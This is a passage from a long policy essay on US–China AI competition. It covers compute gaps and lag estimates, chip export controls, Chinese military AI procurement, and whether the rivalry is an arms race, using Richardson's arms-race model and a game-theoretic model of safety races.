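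Measured lags are mostly shorter than these predictions. Epoch AI has since scored Kimi K3 at 157.3 on its capabilities index, a level that an American model first passed 4.4 months earlier. Solving the formula for *k* with *g* = 11.2 and a lag of 4.4 months gives about 2.4. Moonshot therefore performed as if China had 2.4 times less effective compute than the United States, although China has about seven times less hardware.

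Chinese developers therefore have some advantage worth a factor of three. It may come partly from engineering, partly from the savings of following proven ideas, and partly from distillation. American developers may also use more of their compute to serve customers, and much of the American total belongs to companies that don't build frontier models. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and only some of those five compete at the frontier. Chinese developers' research and engineering do seem to make up for some missing hardware, which counts in favour of premise 3, but a factor of three offsets only part of the sevenfold gap.

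### Export controls up to November 2026

American export controls are one reason *k* is so large. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad controls in October 2022 and extended them repeatedly. From November 2023, companies headquartered in China needed a licence for advanced chips, even for subsidiaries elsewhere. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system and controlled the weights of some models. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

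In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The seller must have the chips tested in the United States and certify that American customers have enough of them. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the exports can't exceed half of the processing power shipped to American customers. Exports anywhere near that limit would greatly increase China's compute, but Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where licences exist.

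These rules mainly governed where chips went. A Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this, and BIS (2026) gave its purpose as stopping companies from using remote access to get around the existing controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main provisions:

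- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. (Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo also count.)
- Compute is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", in one data centre or several linked ones.
- Data centres that already provide this much to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.
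- Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or nearly 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Training a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro on that many would take more than a year. A Chinese company could rent less than the threshold from each of many unconnected data centres, but this would be much more useful for answering customers' questions than for a large training run.

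The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases, normally six months, could stretch to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power overseas.

If each new model were still as close to the American frontier at release, the longer interval would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The formula gives a similar increase, three to four months, for halving a developer's compute. China's overall lag would grow by less if other Chinese developers released good models in between.

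### Do the controls work?

The best evidence that controls slow Chinese developers is that companies pay smugglers or rent chips in Malaysia to get around them, which they wouldn't do if Huawei could supply what they needed. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One source told The Business Times that this was partly due to American defences against distillation, and that the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

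Chinese customers also appear to be leaving foreign data centres. The Business Times reported that Asian operators were looking for American clients to replace them, and that the price of renting a B300 had fallen by 7% since the end of October. Prices can fall for other reasons, so the drop alone is weak evidence.

A common reply is that scarcity forces Chinese developers to become more efficient. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 four days after the rule took effect. The company built it on an existing 750-billion-parameter model and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. DeepSeek's compressed attention and Moonshot's more efficient training could also be responses to a shortage of chips.

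This reply is only partly convincing. American companies also have reason to save compute, since a method that halves the compute needed for training lets them train a model twice as large. More importantly, American companies can use the methods that Chinese developers publish, so publishing them leaves *k* unchanged. Chinese developers would catch up faster by keeping their best methods secret, but they would lose some of the reputation and outside help that openness brings them.

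A better argument against the controls is that they help China's chip industry. Because Chinese buyers can't get Nvidia's best chips, Huawei can sell everything it makes and spend the revenue on better designs. Recorded Future thinks the controls almost certainly led the Chinese government to speed up funding for AI hardware. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Beijing already saw its dependence on foreign high-end chips as a weakness in 2017. The benefits will also be slow to arrive if Huawei is still four years behind in 2030.

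The controls probably delay Chinese developers by several months. For example, if China would have had three times as much compute without them, the formula gives a delay of five to six months. Whether this delay is worth the effort, and whether the United States should tighten the controls further, depends on what it could do with the time.

### China's advantage in electricity

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of Chinese electricity generation that could help the country narrow the gap in AI. Developers in the United States, by contrast, often have the chips and money for a data centre but have to wait for a grid connection.

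Cheap power doesn't save a developer much money. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts four years and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $1,000 a year, compared with $7,500 a year for the chip. Free electricity would cut the total by only about 12%.

More importantly, plentiful power makes inefficient chips usable. The same work takes more Huawei chips than Nvidia chips, and more electricity to run them. This would be a serious problem where power is scarce, but China mostly has enough, so the limit is the number of chips SMIC can make.

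China has substantial data-centre capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. They mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities because published estimates differed by a factor of 15. Their figures include data centres that do no AI work, but if they are right, the American lead is only a little over two to one in data-centre power and about seven to one in AI compute. China could use many more good chips if it could get them. American developers might run into power shortages first, which would make Chinese capacity matter more.

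### If AI does the research

Compute could become much more important if AI systems take over AI research. At present, progress depends on both researchers and the chips for their experiments. A simple model of this is:

research output = √(researchers × compute)

China has slightly more AI researchers than the United States, at least by counts of conference authors (41% against 34%), but about a seventh of the compute. On this model, American research output would be about 2.4 times China's. If AI systems replaced human researchers, China's large supply of graduates would no longer help it much, because the number of researchers would depend on how many copies a country could run, and so on its compute. The United States would then have seven times as many researchers as China and seven times the compute for experiments, so its output would be seven times China's.

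The square root is only an illustration, and researchers may be harder to substitute for compute than it implies. If research mostly involves waiting for experiments to finish, extra AI researchers would add little, which would be another reason that compute matters more than people.

Automated research would also shorten the lag. If it made algorithms improve 28-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, a country with one-seventh of the leader's compute would be five months behind by the formula, down from about ten. But the leader would still have seven times as much effective compute, and five months would bring as much progress as ten do now. The leader could pull further ahead by keeping its AI systems' discoveries secret.

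The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because AI improved so fast at mathematics (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, November 2026). Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the result, and the same is true of much AI research. For example, a program can measure whether a new optimiser lowers a model's error or whether new code runs faster.

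Ege Erdil, who helped produce the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

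In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Choosing which problem to work on and noticing that a benchmark measures the wrong thing are both open-ended. If those are the hard parts of research, human researchers and China's ability to train them will stay valuable even when AI does most of the coding and testing.

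China's chip shortage will limit its research most if AI systems take over much of the work soon. If Patel is right, that will happen while Huawei is still about four years behind Nvidia. If Erdil's median estimate is closer, China has more than a decade to build its own lithography machines and memory.

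## Whether the competition is an arms race

Premise 4 is the claim that rivalry over frontier models is an arms race. People who use the phrase often mean something else, such as companies fighting over customers, or two countries each trying to be first to build a machine that outthinks people. A lead of a few months is worth a different amount in each kind of competition:

| Kind of competition | What the competitors want | What ends it | Value of a few months' lead |
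|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial competition | Customers and profit | Usually nothing | Some sales, until a rival's next release |
| Technology race | Wide use of a new technology and the wealth it brings | Nothing in particular | Small, if use spreads slowly |
| Arms race | Military strength relative to an enemy | War, exhaustion or agreement | Depends on how fast armed forces can use it |
| Race to a finish line | A prize that only the first to arrive can have | Somebody wins | Possibly everything |

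Much of the urgency in Washington comes from the belief that whoever first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches skilled people at most mental work, wins a permanent strategic advantage. Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, describes this belief in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* and thinks it needs much closer examination.

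The belief is true only if AGI would give the winner a lead that nobody could close through research, imitation or theft. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this possibility seriously because AI systems that improve AI could pull ahead very quickly, but they also report doubts, including the view that spies would soon erase any advantage. Chinese developers have followed American ones within months, so no capability has yet given its first developer a lasting lead.

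Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that arms races have no finish line. A race to AGI would have one, so it would not be an arms race, though it could easily start one.

### Scharre's objection and a defence of the term

The best-known critic of the term "arms race" is Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more countries increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other rather than pressures at home. Normal growth is 4–5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race is above 10% and sometimes as high as 25%.

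By this standard, AI fell far short of an arms race. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, or 0.7% of the total. Private companies spent much more, but mostly on things that aren't weapons. Scharre still held this view in December 2025, when he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the competition was "clearly not an arms race". By then, AI's estimated share of the defence budget was about 1%.

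This argument has a gap because Wallace's test measures growth in military spending, while Scharre's figures only give AI's share of it. Suppose AI is 1% of a military budget and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 4%. The whole budget grows by only 5% in the first year, which looks normal, and its growth doesn't pass 10% until the fourth year. A country could rapidly build up military AI for three years before Wallace's test detected it. Scharre's estimates also predate the 2026 war with Iran, in which the United States used AI heavily.

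Smith defines an arms race more loosely, as a lasting rivalry between two hostile powers that leads them to compete in acquiring military capability, with no threshold for spending. The competition between China and the United States in military AI plausibly meets this definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole isn't an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but that it could include one in military applications.

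*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) comes closest to defending the term "arms race" for the United States and China. Historically, arms races have been most dangerous between existing rivals, where they are associated with a markedly higher chance of war, and AI competition is part of an existing rivalry between the two countries. This is a good reason to worry about an AI arms race, but it doesn't show that there is one. The paper treats the resulting increase in the risk of a great-power war as uncertain and possibly modest.

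Some China hawks also reject the term "arms race". The American think tank NIPP (2026), for example, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap. It sees the contest as an industrial competition over chips, factories and talent.

Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. He concedes that there could be an "arms race in speed", like the one biologists describe between foxes and rabbits. If one side's machines make decisions faster, the other has to automate too, and both may end up with less control and no advantage.

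He also fears that armed forces in a hurry will skip tests. During development of the US military's V-22 Osprey aircraft, schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came partly from a funding deadline and not from a foreign rival, so the case is stronger evidence that rushing is dangerous than that rivalry leads militaries to rush.

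### Richardson's model

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote down the standard model of an arms race:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, for instance their annual military spending, and dx/dt is how fast the first country's level is rising. The right-hand side of the first equation has three parts:

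- **ky is the reaction to the rival.** The more arms the other country has, the faster this one adds its own. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes k and l as measures of mutual fear.
- **−ax is fatigue.** Arms cost money, and the more a country already has, the harder it is to add more.
- **g is grievance.** This is the push to arm that would exist even if the rival had no weapons, such as a territorial dispute.

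The second equation does the same for the other country. Spending levels off if ab is greater than kl, because fatigue then outweighs fear. If kl is greater, each country's spending drives up the other's without limit.

For example, take two identical countries with a = 0.3 and g = $10 billion a year. If neither reacts to the other (k = 0), each settles at g / a, or about $33 billion. If k is 0.2, each settles at g / (a − k) = $100 billion, so two-thirds of each country's arms exist only because of the other's. If k is 0.4, spending never settles, and its growth rate approaches Wallace's threshold of 10% a year.

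We can't determine k from growth alone. With k = 0.4, the two countries always have equal arms, so the first equation simplifies to dx/dt = 0.1x + 10. A country that ignores its rival, but where every $1 billion of spending creates a lobby that wins another $0.1 billion the next year, would have the same equation. The two histories would look the same, although only the first is an arms race. Smith calls this the identification problem. The solution is to find a time when one country changed its spending for reasons unrelated to its rival, and see whether the rival followed.

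The model has a mixed record even for ordinary weapons. Smith reports that most surveys find little evidence of stable equations like Richardson's. Such equations fit India and Pakistan better until about 1997, when the pattern seems to have broken down. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that the states in the model make no choices. Richardson more or less agreed, and said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The model is still useful here because it makes clear that a believer in premise 4 has to show that k is well above zero.

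### Reaction to the rival or to the market

Before the First World War, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, so a new German battleship could lead to a new British one. This is a clear case of one country arming in response to another. The equivalent in AI would be the extra military systems, money or computing power that one country adds because of what the other has. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has announced a rule like Britain's.

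Most American spending on AI seems to be a response to the market. Recorded Future projected that American capital spending on AI in 2025 would be at least 30 times 1% of the Pentagon's budget. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and they would presumably spend most of this money even if China had no AI industry.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was a rough test of the kind needed to address Smith's problem. In an arms race, one would expect a surprise advance by a rival to raise demand for the means of competing, such as chips. Instead, Nvidia's shares crashed, apparently because investors thought cheaper methods would reduce the need for chips. They turned out to be wrong about demand, but they clearly weren't pricing in an arms race.

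The Chinese case is less clear. American AI runs mainly on private investment and Chinese AI on state planning, according to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), and a planner can react to a rival more directly than a market can. Chips are the best example, since American export controls almost certainly led Beijing to speed up its funding for AI hardware. But China was responding to being cut off rather than to an American weapon, so in Richardson's model its response belongs in the grievance term, g, as much as in the reaction term, k.

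Each government shows some signs of seeing the other country's commercial models as a threat. According to ABC News, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT in September 2026 as examples of AI that makes it easier to find and "weaponize" security flaws. Two months earlier, American and British government testers had measured the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. If either government starts buying AI because of such fears, k will rise.

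Leaders respond to what they believe a rival has, so talk of an arms race can prompt them to race. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026) argues that the race framing already shapes budgets and military planning, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats it as a political tool against regulation.

### Military-civil fusion

China's leaders have been trying to connect civilian and military industry since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made central to defence policy, is more ambitious. It is meant to let technology pass between the two sectors and let civilian companies compete for defence contracts. Beijing uses the term less in public now, but *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) argues that the goals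 have not changed.

To find out who supplies the People's Liberation Army (PLA), McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and CSET looked closely at the 338 that won at least two.

Nearly three-quarters of the 338 contract winners were companies that report no state ownership. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. However, 11 of the 15 biggest winners were established suppliers, either state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. They included members of a group of universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. Many of the supposedly private companies probably also have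 informal links to the state.

Some universities without well-documented defence ties also won contracts for products with clear military uses. This matters for the whole arms-race argument because it means Chinese research can contribute to military power without frontier models. A laboratory that is good at spotting ships in satellite images is useful to a navy even if the country's best chatbot is six months behind its American rivals.

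The contracts are small compared with China's military spending. The 2,090 notices that included a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, while the military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. Between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, the value of the contracts rose by 12.5% and their number by 20%. (McFaul and colleagues give the second figure as 16%, but their counts of 1,039 and 1,249 imply 20%.) The increase in value was only $20 million, although growth of 12.5% would seem to meet Wallace's standard for an arms race. These figures exclude classified contracts, so the real total must be larger, perhaps much larger. McFaul and colleagues can't tell whether the fusion policy brought in the new suppliers or they would have come anyway.

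### What the Chinese armed forces ask for

The PLA's requests for bids are better evidence of why it buys than its contract awards, which show who sells to it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years.

Many of the requests were for technology to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. This is the strongest evidence for k in the debate, because the PLA is buying AI with particular American forces in mind. But those forces are mostly ships and satellites, so China is reacting to American military power in general rather than to American AI. Smith's example of this kind of lopsided arms race is the one between castle builders and makers of siege engines.

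The PLA also asked for software to help commanders make decisions faster. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. These requests are less clearly a reaction to the United States. Israel and Ukraine have built decision software too, so the PLA may just be following a worldwide trend.

The requests list what the PLA wants, so they are weak evidence of what it has. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. The documents are no longer online and CSET doesn't cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check its interpretation of them.

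The PLA has admitted to some serious obstacles. It wants decision software partly to make up for weaknesses in its own officer corps, but weak officers are also less likely to notice when the software is wrong. The big state arms companies have struggled to develop the technology. Bresnick's earlier CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts worried that technical problems would keep China from getting the full benefit of military AI.

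The current and former Chinese officers Scharre has talked to were also sceptical of AI and wanted people to supervise it. This contrasts with the common view in Washington that an authoritarian government will automate eagerly because it distrusts its own people. Scharre worries more that the PLA will accept unreliable systems because it feels behind, or because Xi has ordered them.

### Maven in the Iran war

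The United States has much more experience than China of using AI in combat. Its main system is Palantir's Maven, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

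One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. The cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

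Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model, Claude, at the time of the Minab strike, but Claude's role is also unclear. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

If the reports about Claude are right, they weaken one of Scharre's best arguments. He told 80,000 Hours that a lead of six to 12 months between laboratories "means nothing" when the American military is five or ten years behind the frontier in adopting AI. At least one important system, Maven, seems to have been much closer to the frontier. The lead could matter even more in hacking, where an intelligence agency may be able to use a new model without building a weapon around it.

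Maven is weak evidence of an arms race with China, because the Pentagon started it in 2017 to help analysts get through drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The speed of the Iranian campaign may now provoke a Chinese reaction, though. The PLA was asking for faster decision software before the war, and it has presumably studied what Maven did.

Premise 4 therefore looks wrong about frontier models in general. Companies build them, mostly for customers, and there is little sign that either country's total spending follows the other's. The premise is more accurate for a smaller competition in military AI, especially in detecting enemy forces and making decisions quickly. Public evidence on that competition is limited, and most of it covers 2023 and 2024.

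### What China is aiming for

If the Chinese government mainly wants economic growth from AI, it is less of a rival in a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Most of what its leaders say and do in public suggests that growth is the main aim. The "AI Plus" initiative of 2025 focuses on adoption, and *How China Caught Up on AI* (Campbell, 2026) contrasts America's pursuit of breakthroughs with China's emphasis on scale, speed and real-world use. Chinese leaders have called for faster development and self-reliance, but also for control of the risks.

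Some Chinese scholars don't think China should try to win outright. Huang Ping, whose essay Sinification translated, thinks China should aim for rough parity with the United States and not try to "crush" it. He believes the American side wants indisputable dominance, with AI as a new kind of "colonial" tool. Because Huang is an academic, his recommendations are only indirect evidence of what Beijing wants, but they do show how American talk of winning sounds from China.

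Rendall and colleagues conclude that China isn't obviously behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They also quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's open-weight releases fit this view, as they contrast with the Soviet Union's secrecy about its warhead designs.

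There is evidence on the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The same year Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, proposed that China give AGI the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and named superintelligence as the ultimate aim.

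People who doubt that China is racing have answers to most of this. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. Company bosses everywhere talk about AGI to attract investors and staff, and their aims may differ from the government's. Zhu's proposal was a request for more support, which suggests that the government wasn't yet giving AGI that priority.

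People who believe in the race can reply that a secret programme wouldn't appear in public documents, and that a push for adoption doesn't rule out a push for AGI, since both need better models and more chips. NIPP suspects China's motives even when China calls for limits, arguing that China is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. That is possible, but if calls for restraint count as evidence that China is racing, it's hard to see what could count as evidence against it.

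American behaviour can also be read in more than one way. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington loosened its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, an odd decision for a country in an arms race. A month after their paper came out, Washington tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. The two decisions don't fit a consistent strategy very well.

The Chinese government probably wants growth, self-reliance and a stronger military more than it wants to be first to superintelligence. Several leading Chinese companies do want to build AGI. The government could adopt their goal fairly quickly if AGI began to look close, or if it became convinced that the United States was about to build it alone.

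### The talks of 2026

The two governments have started to discuss these risks directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. It is important to separate what the governments published from what officials said:

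- China's account of the meeting said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".
- Trump said that the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's November report, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

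The only evidence for the most concrete commitment is therefore one American official's statement. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written accounts.

Even if it were put in writing, Bessent's version might not change much. If Amodei is right that a human makes the final decision with Maven, the strikes on Iran already met the standard. A person who approves a target every minute or two is involved in the decision but may have no time to question it. Such a rule would also be hard to verify. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that earlier arms races had weapons that could be counted, such as battleships and missiles. Neither government can easily count how often the other's officers overrule their software.

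## What policies a narrow American lead is used to support

Premise 5 is the recommendation that the United States should therefore act in a certain way. People who broadly agree on the size of the American lead use it to support opposite policies. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, put China three to six months behind and wanted fewer rules for American developers. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also considers the lead short, but concludes that the United States should pause AI research and negotiate with Beijing. (Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.)

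The number of months can't decide between them, because each policy also needs premises that have little to do with the gap:

| Policy | Why a short lead seems to support it | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Build faster | China could soon overtake | Speed lengthens the lead, and haste does little harm |
| Tighten chip controls | China is close enough for chips to decide the outcome | Controls slow Chinese AI more than they help Chinese chipmakers |
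| Sell China more chips | Controls have failed to keep China far behind | Chinese buyers would stay dependent on American chips |
| Fund science | A larger research base will eventually win | American companies benefit from public research before their rivals do |
| Spend the lead on safety | The lead is a limited stock of time | A few months are enough, and developers use them well |
| Negotiate limits | Neither country can win safely | Each country can check that the other complies |

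### Building faster

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the main official argument for building AI faster. It describes a race for global dominance and proposes cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and power plants, and exporting American AI to allies. It also supports stricter enforcement of chip controls, and so combines building faster with holding China back. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal op-ed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the former White House official Matt Pottinger, recommended the same combination six months earlier.

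The weak point is the assumption that faster development lengthens the lead. A follower that copies every advance four months later stays four months behind at any speed, so both countries would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, without anyone gaining more time to test a model. Faster development would still widen the gap in ability, because four months would contain more progress, and that could matter a lot in hacking.

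Some of the companies that would do the building have changed their minds. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. Supporters of speed correctly answer that many of the plan's measures, such as faster grid connections, are useful whether or not there is a race. This is their best argument, but it justifies those measures on grounds other than the Chinese threat.

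### Tighter or looser chip controls

Many commentators took DeepSeek's R1 as proof that export controls had failed. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in an essay on DeepSeek in January 2025. He considered DeepSeek's V3 about as good as American models that were seven to ten months older, and argued as follows:

1. When training becomes more efficient, developers spend the savings on smarter models, so demand for chips doesn't fall.
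2. AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything will take millions of chips, and will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.
3. China has engineers who are good enough to build it.
4. The supply of chips therefore decides whether one country or two will have such AI.

Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". His company, Anthropic, still holds this view, and its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra (2025), told senators that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible.

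Anthropic's *2028* (2026) aims for a US lead of 12 to 24 months. The company wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres and deter distillation. It cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. An 11-fold gap translates into a lag of about a year under the formula for converting compute gaps into time. But Chinese developers currently perform as if their sevenfold disadvantage were only 2.4-fold. If they kept that efficiency, an 11-fold gap would set them back only six or seven months. A 12-month lead therefore looks possible if the restrictions on distillation also work, while a 24-month lead would probably require Chinese developers to depend on Huawei alone for chips.

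A long lead might also be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that Beijing could see it as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Since a Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip, this is a serious objection to assuming that a bigger lead is automatically safer.

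People who want looser controls usually define winning differently. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan measures success by market share, which favours selling chips to China. On this view, sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of revenue. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says policymakers never specified what advantages China would gain from reaching AGI first.

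There is some evidence that controls encourage self-reliance. Kyle Chan told a House committee that China is trying to localise nearly every part of chipmaking in the face of the controls.

Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow self-sufficiency. If this executive is right, selling chips would strengthen Chinese AI now without weakening Huawei later. Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where licences exist, which is another problem for Krishnan's position. The case for moderately tight controls seems stronger than the case for open sales, but much weaker than Anthropic's confidence in a two-year lead suggests.

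### Funding science

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has argued for years that the United States should respond to Chinese innovation with more public research funding and faster adoption of new technology. This policy fits premises 1 to 3 best because it makes research capacity the focus of competition.

The argument for funding university research also has the same problems as premise 3. Chinese companies can read what American universities publish, and a grant awarded in 2027 may not influence a commercial model until the 2030s. The results will come too late to affect the race if AI can do most AI research within a couple of years, but they could matter a great deal if full automation comes around 2040.

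Roughly two-thirds of the NeurIPS authors who work in the United States came from abroad, so making it easier for them to stay would probably strengthen American research sooner than new grants would, and it may cost less. Both policies would be worthwhile even if there were no race, which can't be said of most of the others.

### The precipice model

A narrow lead could be dangerous for the leader as well as the follower. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

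A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams and both capabilities are public. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The follower reasons like this:

1. To win, it must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ.
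2. If it goes just below that level and wins, its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
4. Cutting safety to win is therefore better when *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

If the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*, the follower undercuts it and the leader has to cut its own safety in response. They continue until the leader reaches:

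*s* = Δ/*e* (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*)

At this point the follower has no reason to lower its safety further. For example, with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, if the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the follower can win with a safety just under 0.4. That gives it a payoff of about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for giving up. If the leader chooses 0.2, winning and giving up both give the follower 0.1, so the race to the bottom stops.

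| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |

Tripling the lead halves the risk, which supports Anthropic's argument that a close race would push companies to skip safety measures. Reducing enmity (*e*) helps nearly as much, and much of the argument about China is about how large *e* is. Amodei believes that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" and could let China dominate democracies militarily, which implies a high *e*. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarian rule at home doesn't make a country a threat to others. That is logically sound, but the Chinese military's requests for AI to find American ships suggest that *e* shouldn't be close to zero.

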